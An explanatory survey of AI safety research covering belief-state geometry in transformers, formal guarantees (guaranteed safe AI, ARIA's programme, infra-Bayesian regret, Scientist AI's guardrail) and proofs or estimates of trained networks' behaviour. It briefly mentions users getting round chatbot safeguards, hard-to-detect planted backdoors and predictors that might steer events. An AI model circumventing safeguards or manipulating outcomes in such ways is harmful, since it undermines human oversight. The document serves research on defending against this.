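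For any number of states, write the belief as a row vector $\eta$. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer had given to the symbol $x$. In the example, $\eta T^{(1)}=(0.37,\,0.13)$, and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives $(0.74,\,0.26)$.

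A belief state often contains more than the next prediction requires. Consider a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. After "10", the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. A recurrent network carries only its internal state forward, so that state must distinguish these two histories for the network to predict as well as possible. A transformer can access the earlier text at every step, so it is a hypothesis that its internal state must also distinguish them.

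### The fractal experiment

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this hypothesis on Mess3, a process with three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

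A belief about which of three states the generator is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter has a fixed rule for moving points in the triangle. Applying the three rules in every possible sequence produces a fractal, with smaller copies of the pattern inside larger ones. Although the generator has only three states, its ideal predictor needs infinitely many belief states.

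Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. Its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, had 64 numbers at each position. They recorded the final activations $a$ for every possible input and calculated the exact belief $b$ for each one. Ordinary linear regression then gave the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that minimised the squared error in

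$$b \approx Wa + c .$$

If the activations represent the belief states linearly, the fractal should appear on a plane in the 64-dimensional space. It did, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 input variables can find a pattern that is not there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It was still visible when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

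In Mess3, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief, so the fractal alone does not show that the network represents anything beyond those probabilities. A better test used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-bit prediction. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but a regression on all the layers recovered them. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit predictions, $R^2$ was only 0.31.

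The theory does not require the image of the beliefs to be linear, and a hand-built transformer had already solved the second task without a linear one. The linearity is therefore an experimental finding about the solutions that training reaches.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head works on all positions in parallel and can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what updating looks like under this constraint:

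$$\text{estimate} = \pi + \sum_s \bigl[\Pr(\text{state}\mid z_s)-\pi\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols arrive, and each bracket is the correction to $\pi$ that would follow from observing $z_s$ alone.

In the two-state example, a single 1 raises the probability of A by 0.24, and each further step multiplies this correction by 0.8. After two 1s the formula gives $0.5+0.24+0.192=0.93$, but the exact belief is 0.84. After three 1s it gives 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. Adding separate corrections counts overlapping evidence twice, and a later part of the network has to correct the error.

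Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 processes. Attention to earlier letters faded with distance at close to the predicted rate. The activations just after attention formed a different fractal from the belief fractal, which appeared after the feed-forward layer. The 2024 experiment had left open how a network might compute its beliefs, and this result gives a detailed answer for one small family of processes.

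### Many hidden variables at once

Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a network's residual stream. A joint belief about $N$ independent variables with three states each needs $3^N-1$ dimensions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. Separate beliefs about each variable need only $2N$ dimensions in total, or 40.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proves that keeping a separate belief about each variable loses no information if the variables evolve independently given the observed token. In the paper's experiment, the outputs of five small processes were combined into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. The training data did not label the five parts of each token. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate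 beliefs would vary in a total of 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135.

They also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training and used more only later. This bias toward separate tracking could make large networks easier to interpret, but it also means that a network may not represent connections between variables for part of its training.

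Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the result to agents that respond to each other's actions. Their transformers represented a separate belief about each agent. When they replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the altered belief. The method did not work for every process they tried. Factoring could also fail when they left one agent's actions out of the data. In one example, the ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Ordinary text omits much of what people do, so the same difficulty may arise in language.

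### Language models and natural text

No one knows the process that generates real text. Shai and colleagues reply that a hidden Markov process can represent any source of token sequences, if it may have infinitely many states and rules that change over time. Many different generators can produce the same data, but they all share one minimal description of what the past implies about the future. The theory is therefore very general, but researchers can't use it alone to predict the geometry in a model trained on English, so they have looked for cases in which they know at least part of the process.

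One approach is to give an already trained language model a long sequence from a known process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues did this with six open models and 40 processes, writing the symbols as letters in prompts of 20,000 tokens. The models learned to predict the sequences from the prompt alone. Linear regressions on the activations recovered the belief states, with an $R^2$ at the best layer between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better linear estimate of the belief than the true next-token probabilities did. Inserting a different belief into the later layers shifted the predictions towards those that belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. However, they chose processes that the models could predict well, and they could not rule out that only the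 part of the belief that determines the next-token probabilities affected the output.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 processes and reached a rival account, in which the models approximate the ideal answer from a short window of recent symbols. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because old evidence also fades from a true belief state. In the two-state example, an observation keeps at most about 11% of its effect on the log-odds after ten further steps. Balcells and colleagues found that the models' final predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. The models' activations seemed to contain additional information that the output did not fully use.

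A second approach plants a known variable in ordinary-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a language model to write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on these documents represented the ideal belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight styles of text, and only a small part from learning how one follows another.

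The most direct search used a real model and real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked in Gemma-2-9B for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to track grammatical person. Pushing the activations towards its corners scored 0.42 for changing the text as expected, but a random group scored 0.36. Levinson regards the results as preliminary because no one has the labelled data needed to check whether these shapes represent probabilities.

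### Whether the network uses what a regression reads out

Even a perfect readout would not show that a network relies on the information, and Shai and colleagues (2024) tested no interventions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested interventions on the same trained network. Changing the activations along the directions that ordinary regression had found barely affected the output.

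The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, ordinary regression uses the weight on the left below. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, uses the one on the right:

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance}}, \qquad w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

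where $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance and covariance of 1, and another has 0.0001 for both. Ordinary regression gives both a weight of 1, even though the activations hardly move along the second. With $\lambda/n=0.01$, the weights become 0.99 and 0.0099. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the squared weight.

Emneby and colleagues then chose the ridge penalty that made interventions work best. The resulting readout had about 40 times the squared error of the ordinary one, and its fractal was visibly distorted. But changing the activations along the readout's directions moved the predictions largely as Bayes' rule requires, although the control was only partial and a clear error remained. The network therefore does use a linear image of its beliefs, which was the central claim of 2024, but the image is less exact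 than the published picture suggested.

Language models can fail the same test. Dai and colleagues decoded beliefs accurately from OLMo-2-1B, but the model's predictions did not change accordingly when they replaced the whole activation vector at the current position. Balcells and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they fit their intervention directions by predicting activations from beliefs, rather than beliefs from activations, and this method does not favour low-variance directions.

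### Beliefs and goals

A belief state describes the information a predictor has about the source of its data. Alignment researchers also want to know a system's goals. A language model may represent the goals of the person whose text it is continuing, but it need not share them.

Simplex argues that its approach connects training data to a network's internals and behaviour, and plans to build safety benchmarks on that connection. Shai and colleagues suggest that separate subspaces could show which behaviours developers can adjust independently, and why fine-tuning a model on one kind of task sometimes changes its behaviour on others. Ehrlich and colleagues hope people will be able to audit and steer a model one component at a time.

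These are reasons to expect better inspection tools, but they do not show how to identify a goal. Suppose two agents watch the two-state process, one rewarded for pressing a button when the state is A and the other for pressing it when the state is B. After seeing a 1, both give A a probability of 0.74, but only the first presses the button. Their belief states are identical, so to tell the agents apart, a researcher would have to study how each one turns its beliefs into actions.

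## Guarantees built into the design or training of an AI system

Some researchers want to prove that a system is safe because of how it is built or trained, without relying on reading beliefs or goals out of a network. The proposed theorems cover the actions a system can take, the losses of an agent that learns as it acts, or the kind of predictor that training produces.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

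*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give enough assurance about powerful systems. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. The paper draws a comparison with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers understood the theory better.

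Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails. For a specification $\varphi$, a set of world models $\mathcal M$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$, one form of the guarantee is

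$$\Pr_M(\text{the system violates } \varphi) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal M .$$

A set of models is useful when designers cannot assign probabilities, to human behaviour for example. The designers can instead describe the range of things a person might do and require the specification to hold for everything in that range.

Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall, and the specification is that the car must not crash into it. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second. The world model says that full braking always reduces the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, so the car can stop within $v^2/10$ metres. Define

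$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

A simple supervisor program lets the network drive while $B$ is positive and brakes fully when $B$ reaches zero. Under full braking, $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$ and $v^2/10$ shrinks at least as fast, so $B$ never becomes negative and the car always has room to stop.

The function $B$ is a type of certificate that engineers call a barrier function. The argument can be checked in a few lines, and it holds whichever network drives the car. The supervisor needs $B$ because checking the specification alone would reveal the danger too late. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the car has not hit anything, but it needs 40 metres to stop.

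The proof applies only if the world matches the model. If ice halves the braking power, a car that starts to brake 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second hits it at about 14 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but 37% for a million. They recommend watching for observations that contradict the model, and having a trusted backup controller ready to take over.

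This approach requires people to understand the world model instead of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues think that may often be easier, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, but they acknowledge that this could vary by domain.

### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this idea with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, and made David Dalrymple the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

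The programme has since cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for building mathematical models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time.

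The programme ends in 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. In an earlier American project, verified software, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attack by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The new projects will test whether AI can make such software practical on a larger scale, but not whether a gatekeeper can make a general-purpose AI safe.

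### Regret and irreversible mistakes

Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model before the system acts. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme concerns agents that have to learn how their environment works while acting in it. The usual measure of their success is regret, the extra loss an agent suffers because it did not know the environment from the start. If an environment $e$ imposes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 at each of $T$ steps, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

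$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,e) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{e}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\Bigr] - \min_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{e}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\Bigr].$$

A regret bound is a proof that one policy keeps regret small in every environment of some class. If the bound grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, the agent's average loss per step approaches the best possible.

Consider an agent with two buttons, A and B. One always gives a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can press A once and switch to B if A gives a loss of 1. Its regret is then at most 1, however long it continues.

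Now suppose that the first press is irreversible. In environment 1, pressing A leads to a loss of 0 at every step from then on, and pressing B leads to a loss of 1. In environment 2, the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses A with probability $p$ has an expected regret of $(1-p)T$ in environment 1 and $pT$ in environment 2. These add up to $T$, so the regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one environment. No policy can guarantee less than $T/2$ in both, because the agent learns which button is safe only after it has pressed one.

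*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this example to illustrate a trap, an action with irrevocable consequences, and calls the general problem of traps a big open question. Many regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, for instance because it resets after each episode. An agent could also ask a person who knows which button is safe, but the difficult case for alignment is an irreversible action that no one has tried.

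### Planning for the worst member of a set

Separately, the guarantees of ordinary Bayesian learning usually assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. But the real world is far too complicated for an agent inside it to have a complete hypothesis about it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) is meant to solve this problem.

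An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set $K$ of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set, and chooses

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{e\in K}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{e}[U],$$

where $U$ is the utility it receives. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this to playing against an adversary who picks a distribution from the set.

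Suppose an agent can cross an old bridge or take a detour. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and $-20$ if it fails, and the detour is worth 1. The agent knows only that the probability of the bridge holding is between 0.6 and 0.95. A Bayesian who treats every value in this range as equally likely gives crossing an expected value of 3.25, and crosses. An infra-Bayesian uses the worst value, 0.6, which gives crossing an expected value of $-2$, and takes the detour.

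A learning agent considers many such sets and uses its experience to narrow them down. One hypothesis might be that every second symbol in a sequence is 0 and the others could be anything. The agent can learn this pattern and use it without a model of the remaining symbols. If the true environment belongs to a set $K$, the goal is to guarantee the agent a result nearly as good as the best worst-case result for $K$.

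Researchers have proved such guarantees for several kinds of problem. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) treats repeated choices as a game against an adversary and proves a bound on regret relative to the value of the game. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves a more general result and improves on the best earlier bounds in two special cases. It does not address computational efficiency, so its algorithms may be far too slow to use.

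Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of traps. If both irreversible environments are in one set $K$, the best worst-case policy is to toss a coin, with an expected loss of $T/2$. An agent that does this has no regret relative to the value of the game, but it still has an even chance of a permanent disaster. The bound also takes the loss function as given, so it protects people only if the losses reflect what they care about.

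### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A third kind of guarantee concerns what training is likely to produce. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The trained predictor $Q$ approximates a target $P_n$, which is a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world rather than over a network's parameters.

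The training data distinguish facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts, while most other text is recorded as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. The predictor has to explain why people make these claims, and one possible explanation is that a claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the predictor less likely to imitate people and take on their goals.

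Training must also ignore the consequences of the predictor's answers. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank and so come true. If developers rewarded predictors whose published forecasts proved correct, they might get one that steers events. Scientist AI instead trains on a fixed data set, and developers must not use the effects of its deployed answers to reward it or to choose between versions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

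A guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses $Q$ to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event $H$, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The theorem is about predictors that underestimate harm and so get past this check. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ under $P_n$ by more than a chosen limit. If the probability of $H$ would be one in a million with no answers, a limit of 0.69 allows it to rise to about two in a million.

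Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random parameters, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases this fraction within a band. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_{\text{bands } b}\Pr(\text{dangerous}\mid b)\,\Pr(b) \;\le\; C R .$$

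The theorem holds because, within each band, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $C$ times its starting value, and that starting value is at most $R$. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$. If $R$ is $10^{-12}$ and $C$ is 1,000, this bound is one in a billion. With the same $R$ and a $C$ of $10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which provides no protection.

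The theorem assumes that $C$ is finite and that training cannot reach predictors that were impossible at the start. Everything else depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small, and Bengio and colleagues argue informally that they are. They expect $C$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors. They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, for a mental-health chatbot to harm 100 users, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

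Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors with a common cause would make $R$ far larger. If one predictor in a million in some band had a single bias that made it overlook this whole type of harm, $R$ would be at least one in a million. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a band, perhaps with SGLD, but they note that this could show that $R$ is too large without being able to certify that it is small.

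They also say that the guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Harm is measured by $P_n$, so the guarantee also excludes hazards that the data do not reveal. Even a perfect predictor would need a further assumption, because many acceptable answers might together cause unacceptable harm. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of $H$ by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. The procedure for separating facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements.

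Someone also has to define $H$. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that an imperfect definition is acceptable here because it is used only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, never as a training objective.

### Whether undecidability rules out guarantees

Some critics think that mathematics rules out all guarantees for AI. *The Verification Gap*, for instance, uses Rice's theorem to argue that universal verification of AI safety is impossible. The theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

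No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever send a certain forbidden command. Suppose a checker could. For any harmless program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ and sends the command once $P$ finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when $P$ finishes, so the checker could tell whether any harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

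The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. Many individual programs are still easy to prove safe, and a checker can reject any program that comes without a proof. Designers can also restrict what they build. In the car example, no algorithm can predict what every possible driving program will do, but the supervisor keeps the car safe whichever one is used. A collaborator of Max Tegmark argued in the discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody needs to verify software in general if developers design their systems to be verifiable.

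A neural network that takes inputs of fixed length and does a fixed amount of arithmetic always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. In principle, a computer could check every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ inputs of 100 tokens, far too many to check in practice. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm handles every case efficiently. This result concerns the hardest cases in a class, which a careful design may avoid. However, the general problem of undecidability returns if an AI agent can write and run arbitrary code, unless something checks the code first.

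Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a different impossibility result. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. No system can meet all three definitions. The result depends on how strict these definitions are. A safe and trusted system may fail only the third, by declining to answer some questions that people can answer, and could still be very useful.

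### Whether the proof is the hard part

A more practical objection is that a proof about the real world needs an accurate model of it. Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

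Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify whether a DNA sequence's risk of harm is below a conservative limit. This requires a model of how molecular structures cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

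Writing the specification is also difficult. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with the advice. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions and fail once a powerful system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human behaviour does not fully solve the problem, because most sources of data fit several sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. Ammann agrees that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions, and the ARIA programme funds tools to help people examine them.

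Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection about world models. They say a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

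The last of these is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't make them easier to get right. Including uncertainty keeps a guarantee from overstating safety, but may make it too weak to be useful. If a model allows a 5% chance of harm through some unknown route, no proof based on it can bring the risk below 5%. The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest, because carrying out one plan, such as burning down a building, takes less knowledge than ruling out every harmful effect of every permitted action.

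Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal specification of what the system should do, and that future AI could help to write and criticise these specifications. They also point to tasks with much simpler specifications, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or computers that no one can log into without the right credentials. A car's designers can specify that it must avoid collisions even if they cannot define what it means to recognise every object correctly.

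The approach is most convincing in these narrower cases, which also fit ARIA's move towards cybersecurity. The world model still matters in them, because attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to extend the proofs to chips, sensors and memory.

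## Proofs and estimates about a network already trained

The guarantees in the previous section come from how a system is designed or trained. Most networks are trained in the ordinary way and have no such guarantee, so anyone who wants one has to derive it from the network's weights. Some researchers try to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts estimates that lack the certainty of proof.

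### Why nobody can check every input

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences of four tokens, which a computer can easily check. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, as a language model's might, there are $6.25\times10^{18}$ sequences of that length, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 200 years.

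Testing a random sample is far cheaper, but a million random inputs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to shorten the proof of its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

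The head works by attending mostly to large numbers and copying whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as a 38.

To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a number from a network's weights. They proved by hand that, for any network with this design, the number never exceeds that network's accuracy. Running such a program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy, and the amount of arithmetic in the run measures the length of the proof.

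One proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Take the sequence 12, 7, 40, 20. If neither the 12 nor the 7 can change the answer from 40 by itself, no mixture of them can. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases grows roughly as the cube of the vocabulary size, instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs avoid listing these triples by treating attention as depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and assuming the worst case for whatever this leaves out.

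| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion |
| Three numbers at a time ("cubic") | 95.31% | $2^{25}$, about 34 million |
| Shorter ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |

The averaging trick in the last two rows uses some knowledge of a function's structure to tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a program has to find a lower bound on the minimum of $f + g$, where both terms depend on a variable $y$. When $y=1$, $f$ is 10 and $g$ is close to $-10$. When $y=2$, both are close to 0. The sum is always near 0, but minimising the terms separately gives a bound of about $-10$, because $f$ is smallest at $y=2$ and $g$ at $y=1$. If $g$ is known to depend mainly on $y$, its average for each $y$ can be subtracted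 from $g$ and added to $f$. Minimising the two new terms separately then gives a bound near 0.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that proofs tended to be shorter when they explained more of the network. Shorter proofs usually gave looser bounds, because the explanation was not exact. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, taking a tight bound as evidence that an explanation is accurate and a short proof as evidence that it is simple.

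These bounds hold with certainty for the network in question, with no sampling error. However, they concern average accuracy, so they are not worst-case guarantees. A bound of 95.31% allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, and it does not show which sequences those are.

### Structureless noise

No explanation captures a trained network exactly. The remainder often has no pattern anyone can find, and Gross and colleagues call it structureless noise. If 10,000 leftover terms each equal $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ and their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in size. A proof that cannot establish anything about the signs has to allow for a total as large as 100.

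Error bounds become looser when errors pass through several steps. In these transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Replacing the product with a single simple pattern causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately, which takes less computation, but they then had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

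Large language models have many more layers than the transformers Gross and colleagues studied, which also lacked the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models. Errors in bounds based on coarse-graining also multiply from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why these errors do not build up in the actual network. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle. As one remedy, they suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens.

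### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make such estimates precise. Their starting point is a default for the average of a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

This is exact if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. Christiano and colleagues use it whenever nobody has noticed a connection between $X$ and $Y$, and revise it when someone does. They call this kind of argument a heuristic argument.

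Suppose two units in a network are each active on 1% of inputs. Let $X$ be 1 when the first is active and 0 otherwise, and define $Y$ the same way for the second. The product $XY$ is 1 only when both are active, and the default estimate of its average is $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$.

Now suppose that someone examines the weights and finds that both units depend on a third, which is active on 2% of inputs. When the third unit is on, each of the others is active half the time, and when it is off, neither is ever active. If they are otherwise independent, the new estimate is

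$$0.02\times0.5\times0.5=0.005,$$

which is 50 times higher. A further discovery could overturn this too. If the first unit responded only to positive values of some signal and the second only to negative ones, the correct answer would be 0.

Mathematicians reason like this about prime numbers. A number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes $x$ and $x+2$ up to $N$. All the known corrections raise this estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes $x$ and $x+1$. One number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

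A heuristic argument can therefore account for structureless noise, which a proof cannot. It treats the 10,000 leftover terms as independent and estimates their total size at about 1, but an undiscovered correlation can make that estimate wrong by any amount. Christiano and colleagues listed properties that a reliable general procedure for making such estimates should have, but knew of no procedure that had them all. They also did not expect every valid new argument to bring an estimate closer to the truth.

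### How an estimate could reveal rare bad behaviour

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the intended use. Let $M$ be an AI model, $D$ a distribution of inputs $x$, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers would search for distributions that make the average of $C(M(x))$ high, and train the model to lower that average. Sampling is too slow for this when catastrophes are rare.

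Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model and detector shows that they are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

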